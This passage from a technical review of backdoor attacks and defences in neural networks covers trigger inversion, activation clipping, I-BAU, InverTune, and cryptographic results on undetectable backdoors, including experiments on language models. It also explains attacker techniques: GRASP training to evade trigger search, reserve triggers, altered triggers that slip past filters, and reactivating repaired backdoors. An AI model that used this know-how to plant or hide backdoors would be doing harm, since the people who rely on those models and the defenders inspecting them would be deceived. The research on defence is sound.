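$$\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

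Here $\theta_b$ is the backdoored weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ is the weights after the extra training. The defender tests several values of $\alpha$, which sets how much to subtract. The method relies on the backdoor and the model's normal abilities occupying largely separate directions in weight space, so that the defender can subtract the backdoor without disturbing those abilities.

With 2,000 examples of the planted trigger, this method left attack success at 1.96% or less in all nine combinations of dataset and attack, and kept about 96% of clean accuracy on average. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the method also works with recovered triggers, keeping over 90% of the model's clean accuracy.

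### How exact must the recovered trigger be?

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes BAERASER as a method that first reconstructs a trigger and then unlearns it by gradient ascent, which means changing the weights to raise the loss on chosen examples. Gradient ascent can easily ruin a model, so BAERASER adds a penalty to protect its accuracy. *Isolate Trigger* credits the work on BAERASER with finding that unlearning can bring attack success below 30% even if the defender uses randomly generated images as triggers, provided the target label is known.

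Exact recovery may still be worth the effort even if random images work, because just under 30% of attacks would still succeed. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training, as it did in the Trojan models.

*Isolate Trigger* nevertheless aims for a close match. With face recognisers, Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's features instead of the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* addresses this problem with a three-stage method.

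1. For each clean image, train a generator to produce a change that strengthens the image's own class, then apply the reverse of that change. This pushes the image away from its class without steering it towards any particular label. If many images of one class end up with the same wrong label, treat that pair of labels as suspicious.
2. Disturb different parts of an image and measure how much the suspect model's output changes. Subtract the change in a clean model trained on the small clean set. Search for the trigger only where the difference is moderate, on the theory that a face's real features cause the strongest response, the trigger a weaker one and noise the weakest.
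3. Apply unlearning with the result.

The first stage avoids a separate search for every label. On GTSRB, it took 0.27 seconds per image, compared with about 75 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The second stage is slower, taking 22 seconds on GTSRB and about 9 minutes on PubFig, but it runs only on images from suspicious classes.

*Isolate Trigger* gives evidence that recovering the trigger more precisely improves the repair. Across six combinations of attack and dataset, the attack success rate after repair rose with the average pixel difference between the recovered and planted triggers. The success rate was 0.04% at the smallest difference, 0.0026, and 2.60% at the largest, 0.2897.

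This pattern doesn't show that a closer match caused the better repair. Both of the poorest matches involve stripes across the whole image, which may be harder to remove for other reasons. A test would repair the same model using closer and poorer matches, but the paper gives repair results only for its own recovered triggers. In a seventh case, the trigger was a smile, so there was no fixed pattern to match. Unlearning still reduced attack success from 100% to 1.78%.

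*InverTune* comes closer to such a test. It is a complete repair pipeline for CLIP, which has no fixed list of labels for the defender to search.

1. Find the target. Create one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, and see which answer becomes more common. In a model with the target "mushroom", that answer's share of predictions rose by about 97 points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a type of mushroom.
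2. Recover a trigger. Search for a mask and pattern that make CLIP match images with the target text. Penalties keep the mask small, the altered image similar to the original, and CLIP's internal representation of the image from moving too far.
3. Locate the backdoor. Find the layers that respond unusually strongly to the recovered trigger, then group their neurons by how much their activations change.
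4. Tune only the affected neurons. Train them to respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones, while keeping the model's usual matches between images and text.

InverTune cut the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model, from 98.36% to 0.49%, while the best rival defence tested left it at 17.78%. InverTune also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 58.32% to 55.25%. It used 50,000 ImageNet images in total, although the final tuning needed only 64. That tuning depends heavily on the requirement to preserve normal matches. Without that requirement, attack success dropped to 0.004%, but the model became useless, with a clean accuracy of 0.12%.

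The researchers then skipped trigger recovery and tuned the neurons against the perturbation from step 1. The attack success rate was 54.33% for BadCLIP and 89.92% for a faint blended pattern, compared with 0.49% and 0.14% for the full method. The perturbation was very good at producing the target answer but poor at identifying the neurons that needed repair.

Imperfect recovered triggers could still be used to repair a model. For one attack, the recovered trigger worked on only 76% of images, but the repair reduced the attack success rate to 0.28%. Together with Trojan Square, these results suggest that a recovered trigger is useful for repair if it activates the backdoor through roughly the same neurons as the planted one. A close visual match between the two triggers probably makes this more likely, but a recovered trigger with a high success rate may still activate different neurons.

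### Searching and repairing in alternation

Neural Cleanse finds a trigger once and then trains against it, although the training changes the model and may expose other patterns that work. I-BAU repeats the search as the weights change. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

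The inner step, max, searches for one perturbation $\delta$, with its size limited by $C$, that makes the model as wrong as possible on all $n$ clean images. The outer step, min, changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct labels $y_i$ despite the perturbation. As in Neural Cleanse, every image receives the same perturbation. But here the perturbation only has to move images away from their correct labels, so the defender does not need to know the target label or test each possible label.

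The obvious approach is to find a perturbation, update the weights, and repeat. In 20 trial runs, Zeng and colleagues found this highly unstable. The update treats $\delta$ as fixed, although the most harmful perturbation changes with the weights. I-BAU accounts for this by using the full gradient,

$$\frac{dH}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}$$

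where $H$ is the average loss in the first formula. The term $\partial H/\partial\theta$ is the usual gradient for a fixed perturbation. The rest corrects for how the perturbation would respond to a change in the weights. If the inner search reached a true peak inside the limit, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ would be zero and the correction would vanish. Real searches stop short of the peak, so the correction matters. Calculating it exactly would be too expensive, and I-BAU approximates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

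Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 clean images. With ten labels, random guessing would choose the target label 10% of the time. Both methods removed a white-square backdoor, leaving attack success rates of 12.30% for I-BAU and 8.76% for Neural Cleanse. For a smooth pattern that is hard to see, I-BAU left 18.30% and Neural Cleanse 46.88%. The difference was largest for the all-to-all attack, where I-BAU left 10.46% and Neural Cleanse 82.88%, though I-BAU also reduced clean accuracy by 6 points.

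I-BAU also needs less data and time than Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, Neural Cleanse left a watermark backdoor with an attack success rate of 99.92%. I-BAU cut that rate to 4.00%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 84.92% to 76.9%. For attacks with a single target on CIFAR-10, I-BAU took about 7 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 385.

Tuning against a universal perturbation worked badly in *InverTune*, but that experiment used one perturbation for the whole repair, while I-BAU computes a new one after each update. The models and tuning methods also differ, so the *InverTune* results do not necessarily conflict with I-BAU's. I-BAU's disadvantage is that the defender learns little from it about the attack, because its perturbations are not aimed at a particular label and need not resemble the planted trigger.

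### Repairs that infer no trigger

Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, then fine-tunes the model on clean data. It works if the backdoor uses neurons that are otherwise idle, but some neurons respond strongly to both clean images and triggers.

Activation clipping keeps all the neurons but limits their output. A trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so it often produces unusually large activations. If a neuron never exceeds 3 on clean images but reaches 12 when the trigger is present, a cap of 4 leaves clean images unaffected and removes most of the trigger's signal.

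Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, choose the caps to keep the clipped model's outputs on clean images close to the original's, and to stop any input from giving one label an extremely large lead over the others. They also run the original and clipped models side by side, and flag an input if clipping sharply reduces the winning label's lead. The table shows average attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The numbers in brackets are how many clean images each method used.

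| Method | Patch | Blended patch | Warp | Input-aware | Faint chessboard | Correctly labelled poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse unlearning (500) | 28.13% | 71.01% | 99.64% | 86.10% | 63.72% | 20.72% |
| Fine-pruning (500) | 86.49% | 84.44% | 0.37% | 4.09% | 55.53% | 13.81% |
| I-BAU (100) | 2.45% | 6.61% | 4.62% | 1.62% | 3.16% | 35.59% |
| Clipping (50) | 2.21% | 4.00% | 4.24% | 1.70% | 26.19% | 1.74% |
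| Clipped and original models compared (50) | 0.09% | 1.24% | 2.66% | 3.37% | 0.45% | 0.01% |

The clipping method's designers ran this test, but Neural Cleanse still did strikingly badly, even though it was given the target label. Even on the simple patch, it left an attack success rate of 28.13%, far higher than in the 2019 experiments. Clipping works poorly against the faint chessboard because that trigger raises activations only slightly above normal levels.

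A defender can apply clipping without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor, which avoids missed detections. However, this reduced the accuracy of clean models from 91.41% to 87.47% with clipping alone and to 88.99% with the two-model comparison.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the defence and trained the backdoor to stay under the caps. This attack succeeded up to 53.08% of the time against clipping, but at that success rate the model's clean accuracy had fallen to 77.77% even without the defence, which might make a buyer suspicious. Comparing the two models still limited attack success to 2.28%.

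### What average accuracy hides

Simple repairs did better in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested six methods with clean sets equal to 5% of the training data. On GTSRB, ordinary fine-tuning reduced a patch attack's success rate to 1.92%, compared with 95.69% in the 2019 experiment. Longer training probably explains part of the difference, since the 2019 experiment allowed only one epoch. Fine-pruning also worked well against patch attacks, leaving a success rate of at most 3.74% on any of the three datasets.

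But the selection procedure favours every method in the comparison. For each repair, Song and colleagues saved several versions of the model and, among those with an attack success rate of 10% or less, chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. A real defender can't choose this way without the planted trigger. The defender could use a recovered trigger instead, even for a repair that doesn't otherwise use one, but with the same risk as with Trojan Square. Even with this selection procedure, fine-tuning never met the 10% limit against input-aware triggers in the main experiments.

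The study focuses mainly on damage that overall accuracy hides. If a test covers 100 equally common classes and one of them loses 50 points of accuracy, overall accuracy drops by only half a point, and gains in other classes can offset even that. A method called D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point, cut the success rate of an input-aware attack on CIFAR-100 to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. But in each of its three runs, some class lost between 24 and 26 points.

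The worst case was ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances. On CIFAR-100 with a patch trigger, it lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points but accuracy on the target class by 52 points. I-BAU almost eliminated the patch attack on GTSRB and lowered overall accuracy by about 1 point, but accuracy on the worst-affected traffic sign fell by 29 points.

Checking only the target label can miss this kind of damage. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target label was never the class harmed most. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes. The defender therefore needs enough clean images to test every class, but a set of 100 images covering 43 types of traffic sign has only two or three of each.

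## Can a backdoor be hidden from trigger inversion?

Most of the backdoors described so far came from attackers who did not try to hide them from a search. But an attacker who expects the buyer to run Neural Cleanse can prepare for it before handing over the model.

### Why ordinary backdoors are easy to find

An ordinary backdoor responds to many near-copies of its trigger. If the trigger is a white square, a light grey square or a white one with a few wrong pixels will often work too. Zhu and colleagues found that backdoors often tolerate noise better than the model's normal task does, which they attribute to most triggers being simple. A search therefore only has to come close enough to the trigger to get a response, and it can then follow the gradient the rest of the way.

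They measure this tolerance with the trigger effective radius. For one triggered image $x'$, this is the size of the smallest change to the trigger that makes the model $f$ change its answer:

$$r(x') = \min\big\{\|\epsilon\| \;:\; \arg\max f(x'+\epsilon) \ne \arg\max f(x')\big\}$$

where $\epsilon$ may alter only the pixels that the trigger covers. The radius of the whole backdoor is the average over many triggered images. Suppose a trigger consists of four white pixels. If the smallest change that disables it darkens each pixel by 50, the radius is $\sqrt{4 \times 50^2}$ = 100. If darkening each pixel by 5 is enough, the radius is only 10.

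Zhu and colleagues measured the radius for ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, then ran Neural Cleanse on ten backdoored and ten clean models for each attack. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC ($r^2$ = 0.60). This correlation covers only ten attacks, which also differ in other ways. Changing the radius while keeping the same trigger gives better evidence.

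### Triggers with a narrow response

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by gradient descent on a loss. With an ordinary backdoor, the loss falls gradually towards the planted trigger, even from far away. If the backdoor tolerates little noise in its trigger, the loss drops only very close to the trigger and is nearly flat around it. A search that starts elsewhere has no useful gradient to follow, and a step of normal size can skip over the low-loss region entirely. Smaller steps make that less likely, but they slow the search down and make it more likely to settle in another local minimum.

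Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for a function of one variable made up of straight segments. They show that the wider the valley, the more likely a search from a random starting point is to end up in it. Real searches adjust thousands of pixel values at once, so the proof supports the explanation but does not establish it for them.

GRASP narrows the range of trigger variations that activate the backdoor. It changes only the training data and can be combined with existing triggers. The table shows detection AUC on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary patch attack with and without GRASP. Random guessing would score 50%.

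| Method | Ordinary patch | Patch with GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% |

Neural Cleanse scored between 52.5% and 64.8% against the GRASP versions of seven attacks across three datasets. Pixel, another inversion method, did better, so GRASP weakens trigger inversion but doesn't always defeat it. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained only two backdoored models per attack for each combination of dataset and network.

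Even with steps a tenth of the smallest size normally used, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of only about 55%.

GRASP also made repair less effective. Unlearning with the trigger that TABOR recovered lowered the ordinary patch's attack success rate by 97.5 percentage points, but the GRASP version's by only 1.5. The triggers recovered from GRASP models also worked almost as well on clean models trained for the same task, so the searches had apparently found natural weaknesses, like the tennis ball, and missed the backdoor. A defender who has a clean model could run the same check, but finding that the recovered trigger is natural would not rule out a planted one.

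In digital tests, the GRASP backdoor, which has a narrow response, mostly worked about as well as the ordinary one when images were compressed or their brightness changed. At the strongest brightness change, the GRASP patch worked on 69.2% of images and the ordinary patch on 74.6%. At the strongest compression, the figures were 42.5% and 39.2%. The tests didn't include photographs of a real sticker, so a narrow response might still make physical triggers less reliable.

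GRASP did not make backdoors easier to find by other means either. ABS is a defence that looks for suspicious neurons. Its AUC against one stealthy attack on CIFAR-10 was 67.4% without GRASP and 63.1% with it. The Microsoft team expects that attackers could use a similar tactic on language models.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

Neural Cleanse looks for a single mask and pattern, but WaNet's warp and input-aware triggers change each image differently.

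Suppose a warp shifts part of a picture by one pixel. In one photograph, a pixel at the edge of a dark pole becomes bright sky, and its brightness rises from 40 to 200. In another, the same pixel is in the middle of a plain wall, and its brightness stays at 90. Neural Cleanse would have to reproduce both results with one mask value and one pattern value. No mask value between 0 and 1 can do this, because a stamp always narrows the brightness gap between the two pixels, and the warp widens it.

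The search can still succeed by luck if the network also responds to some small fixed pattern. This probably explains why Neural Cleanse detected more than half of the warp models in the test by Xu and colleagues.

FeatureRE and UNICORN can search for triggers that change each image differently. But a search that allows more kinds of trigger will also wrongly flag more natural weaknesses as backdoors, which may be why UNICORN raised so many false alarms.

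### Natural features that act as triggers

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs some assumption about the data or the attack. If they are right, a better search can't remove this confusion on its own. Besides the tennis ball, they cite deer antlers, which make models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer" when added to other pictures.

Existing defences rely on different assumptions. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, but one experiment used a hat, which is not especially small. Other defences assume that triggered and clean examples look different inside the network, or that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. Attackers have found ways around both kinds of defence. A fourth group assumes that the features needed for the task appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter, but real datasets contain many useful features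 that are rare.

This is an argument from examples, not a theorem. It also concerns a defender who searches the training data for poisoned examples. A buyer who scans a finished model has less information for separating the two.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

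where $g(k)$ is the model's average performance on new examples with that feature after training on $k$ examples that have it. A strong feature is one that the model learns quickly from each extra example. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, the attacker could have used that feature instead, and a defence would have no reason to flag one before the other. The assumption is reasonable, but it is of little use to a buyer who has only the weights. To measure the strength of one red square, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10.

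### Provably undetectable backdoors

Cryptography gives a more definite limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The paper proves separate results for clients who can only query the model and for clients who can read its weights.

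The result for clients who can only query the model applies to any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its answer when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

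That remains true for a client who reads the weights, because finding such an input would require forging a signature. Trigger inversion therefore cannot work on this model. But the theorem does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden. A client who inspected the network might recognise the check and reject the model without recovering a trigger.

Further training may not repair the model either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but has weights that gradient descent never changes. Unlearning would leave such a model unchanged, although the client would notice that training had no effect.

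The other result hides the backdoor from a client who sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only networks with a single hidden layer. The main version is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, and sgn turns the total into one of two classes. An honest trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The malicious company draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore of the total.

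A client would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the two distributions apart. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. A similar result for neural networks with ReLU, a more common non-linear function, assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

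None of this shows that an ordinary backdoored image model is undetectable. Such a model has many layers, all adjusted by gradient descent, and the attacker usually poisons the training data. In the lattice result, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. A client could also supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, but that would help only clients who rent computing power without also relying on the company to design the model.

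The backdoor in the lattice result is hidden, but it may give the attacker little beyond the weaknesses that the honest model already has. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples for the model in that result than the key holder's.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks. The first layer must be fixed and random and must compress the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Honest and backdoored models are then so statistically similar that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. But this kind of backdoor lets the attacker find two very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, instead of sending inputs to a target label.

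Other researchers have tried to extend the 2022 results to already-trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) does this for classifiers with several layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) objects that a proof of this kind compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has noise added to its weights, rather than with the original itself. Another approach uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code does not reveal how it works. This approach covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes obfuscation as still impractical.

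### When defence is possible

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned labels can't have a cryptographic advantage. The model has to learn the attacker's rule for which inputs count as triggered, using labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

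Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Attack success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when Kaneko used a rule as hard as a lattice problem.

This does not contradict the GRASP results, because Kaneko's defender already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier incident, while Neural Cleanse starts without any. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

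*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the defender receives a model and one particular input, and has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor. The paper includes the input because of the 2022 results, so that the defender does not have to judge the model on its own.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
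2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could start with a function that behaves oddly on that input and present the normal version as the altered one. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

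A defender with unlimited computing power can detect when an input triggers a backdoor by taking a majority vote of learned predictions. The defender labels a small sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns from them to predict the correct answer on the given input, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has about an 82% chance of containing none of the changed answers, so most of the predictions come from clean data.

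This works reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A more flexible family needs more examples to learn from, and a larger sample is more likely to include answers that the backdoor has changed.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with realistic computing power can protect any family of functions that is efficient to learn. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in 1,000 ends at a leaf 20 or more questions deep. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs must sit at a deep leaf in either the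 original or the altered tree, so the defender can reject inputs that end at one.

However, if one-way functions and obfuscation both exist, no efficient defence protects every program of reasonable size. Large neural networks can in principle contain such programs, so the positive results do not cover all large networks. They also do not cover the Post-it note on the stop sign, because the attacker chose that trigger.

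### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing such a backdoor to washing hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method calculates the correct output for a suspicious input from the model's outputs on other, random inputs. Suppose the correct output is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model output 0 for the input 10. The defender splits 10 at random into, say, 4 and 6, gets the outputs 12 and 18, and adds them to get 30. Repeating this with other random splits guards against an occasional wrong output. The attacker cannot predict which inputs the defender will use, and corrupting enough outputs to defeat the method would visibly lower the model's accuracy.

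The full method queries the model using inputs that each look ordinary, and it needs no access to the weights. It works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Another version produces a whole clean model for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

These assumptions are about the task, not the model, so a malicious trainer can't break them. But they rule out most of the tasks discussed so far, because whether a picture shows a stop sign is far from a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models. Activation clipping, which also repairs a model without inferring a trigger, works on image classifiers today but has no such proof.

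A simpler remedy, from the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, is to add random noise to copies of the input and average the model's answers. This neutralises triggers that change the input much less than the noise does. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that every noisy copy gives the wrong result.

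### The 2026 results in cryptography

The undetectability proofs hold only if certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI systems made progress on several related problems in late 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that this gives subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT and many related problems.

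Subexponential algorithms can be far too slow to use. For a problem of size $n = 10{,}000$, an algorithm that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps needs about $10^{30}$ steps, while one that takes $n^3$ needs $10^{12}$. Only polynomial algorithms, like the second, count as efficient in the backdoor theorems. The refutation therefore does not invalidate the theorems, although an attacker might need longer keys for the same practical security. The same applies to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), which gives subexponential algorithms for lattice problems with small errors.

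A quantum algorithm from Anthropic in November comes closer to the assumptions behind the 2022 paper. It works on some structured lattices and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and says that other findings strengthen the case for relying on them. The 2022 theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so an attack that exploits special structure should not affect it. The version based on planted cliques relies on a different problem, which the lattice results do not address.

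On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said that the new post-quantum standards were not among them. If a model's backdoor used one of the weak signature schemes, a defender might be able to forge a signature and so find a working trigger. The theorem would still hold, because it requires only that one secure signature scheme exists. The attacker could use that scheme in the next model.

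## Can an attacker switch triggers after the repair?

An attacker whose trigger stops working after a repair can switch to a reserve trigger or alter the old one until it works again. Altering it can succeed if the repair taught the model to ignore only the recovered pattern and similar ones.

### Triggers kept in reserve

Wang and colleagues tested the first possibility on the GTSRB traffic-sign model. They planted nine triggers, all white squares of 4 by 4 pixels with the same target label. The squares differed only in position, with one in each corner, one on each edge and one in the centre. Each trigger worked on more than 90% of images.

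One pass of detection and unlearning found and removed only one of the nine triggers. After three passes, all nine had attack success rates below 5%. In the same test on the other white-square models, every trigger's success rate fell below 1% on MNIST, 4% on PubFig and 5% on YouTube Face.

Since the first pass removed one trigger, the next two must have removed the other eight. This is probably because the squares looked alike, so a network that learned to ignore them in two or three places also ignored them elsewhere. Nine unrelated patterns might well take more passes.

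The result also depends on each search finding a remaining trigger. All nine squares were of a kind that Neural Cleanse finds easily. An attacker could instead plant one small square along with a large pattern or a photo filter to use later. The first scan would find the square, but the scan after the repair might miss the other trigger.

The defender also has to keep searching without knowing how many triggers there are. The natural point to stop is after a scan that flags no label. For YouTube Face, a full scan takes 5.2 hours, so three passes and a final check would take about 21 hours, plus the time for unlearning.

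### When a changed trigger fails

Altering a trigger is risky for the attacker because the backdoor may not respond to the new version. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models to respond to a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square, then changed the square at test time. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

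These models had not been repaired, so the backdoor was at full strength. A defender can exploit its sensitivity by altering every incoming image. Flipping the images left to right cut the attack success rate on one network from 100% to 1.1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Shrinking them slightly and padding the edges at random worked about as well, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Flipping did not stop a symmetrical trigger, which still worked 95.7% of the time.

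An attacker who expects this can randomly flip and shift the stamped images during training. The square then worked 100% of the time despite either defence. It also worked in photographs of printed images, where the ordinary version failed. So how far an attacker can later vary a trigger depends partly on how they trained the backdoor. But if the GRASP experiments are a guide, a backdoor that tolerates more variation is also easier to find by searching.

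### Altered triggers against an input filter

A filter that checks each input faces the same problem as a repair, since the attacker can look for a trigger that activates the backdoor but not the filter. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on its own filter, which does not need a recovered trigger.

The defender makes two copies of the suspect model. The first is fine-tuned gently on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, so it loses much of its normal ability but keeps the backdoor. Fine-tuning the second copy on correct labels has roughly the opposite effect. For each input $x$, the filter takes the suspect model's answer $\tilde y$ and computes

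$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{second}}(\tilde y \mid x)}{p_{\text{first}}(\tilde y \mid x)}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a copy gives to that answer. Suppose the suspect model reads a stamped stop sign as a speed limit. If the first copy gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05, the score is about 0.05, and the filter rejects the image. An ordinary stop sign might produce probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for "stop", and a score of 9.

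On CIFAR-10, the filter had an average AUC of 99.0% across 12 attacks. Weakening the trigger did not help the attacker much, because the trigger stopped working on most images before it could get past the filter. A pattern blended into the picture at its normal opacity of 20% worked on 90.6% of images. At 15% opacity it worked on 51.6%. At 10% it worked on only 5.0%, and the filter's AUC was still 94.4%.

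A trigger designed to avoid the filter did better. Xie and colleagues assumed that the attacker could build a similar first copy and search for a pattern that activates the suspect model but not the copy. Averaged over eight settings of this search, the AUC fell to 87.0% for the patch backdoor and 57.6% for the blended one, with attack success rates of 73.5% and 68.9%.

Xie and colleagues point out that switching triggers lowers the attacker's success rate or makes the trigger more visible. These drawbacks are not always large. In one setting, the new trigger for the blended backdoor worked on 96.7% of images, and the filter did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 36.4%. The trigger's mask had a norm of 59.1, equivalent to covering about 6% of the image. But some of these patterns may be ordinary adversarial examples that would also fool a clean model, and the test does not distinguish them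 from backdoor triggers.

### Reactivating a repaired backdoor

Two papers from 2024 tested altered triggers on repaired models. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first measured how much of the backdoor was left inside. They identified the neurons most associated with the backdoor and compared their activations on triggered images in three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. The backdoor existence coefficient is

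$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

where $S^{(l)}$ measures how similar two models' activations are in layer $l$ of $N$, and $A$, $D$ and $C$ stand for the backdoored, repaired and clean models. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.9 in some layer, and the clean model's is 0.3, that layer contributes (0.9 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. Many repaired models had high coefficients even though the planted trigger almost never worked on them.

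The researchers then looked for one faint pattern that would make the trigger work again when added to every triggered image. The pattern could change each brightness value by at most 5% of its range. On a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, Neural Cleanse had reduced the attack success rate to 2.01%. The altered trigger raised it to 96.78% if the attacker could read the repaired weights, and to 27.91% if the attacker could only send inputs and see the output scores. Across six repairs and seven attacks, the success rate rose by an average of 77 percentage points with access to the weights and 43 points without it.

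These increases overstate how much of the backdoor survived, because the same method also fools clean models. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with access to the weights succeeded 85.00% of the time on clean models and 93.92% on repaired ones. For an attacker limited to queries, the rates were 56.98% and 59.93%. The repaired group also includes four models on which Neural Cleanse had not reduced the attack at all. Without those four, the query-only rate for repaired models falls to about 56%, no higher than for clean ones.

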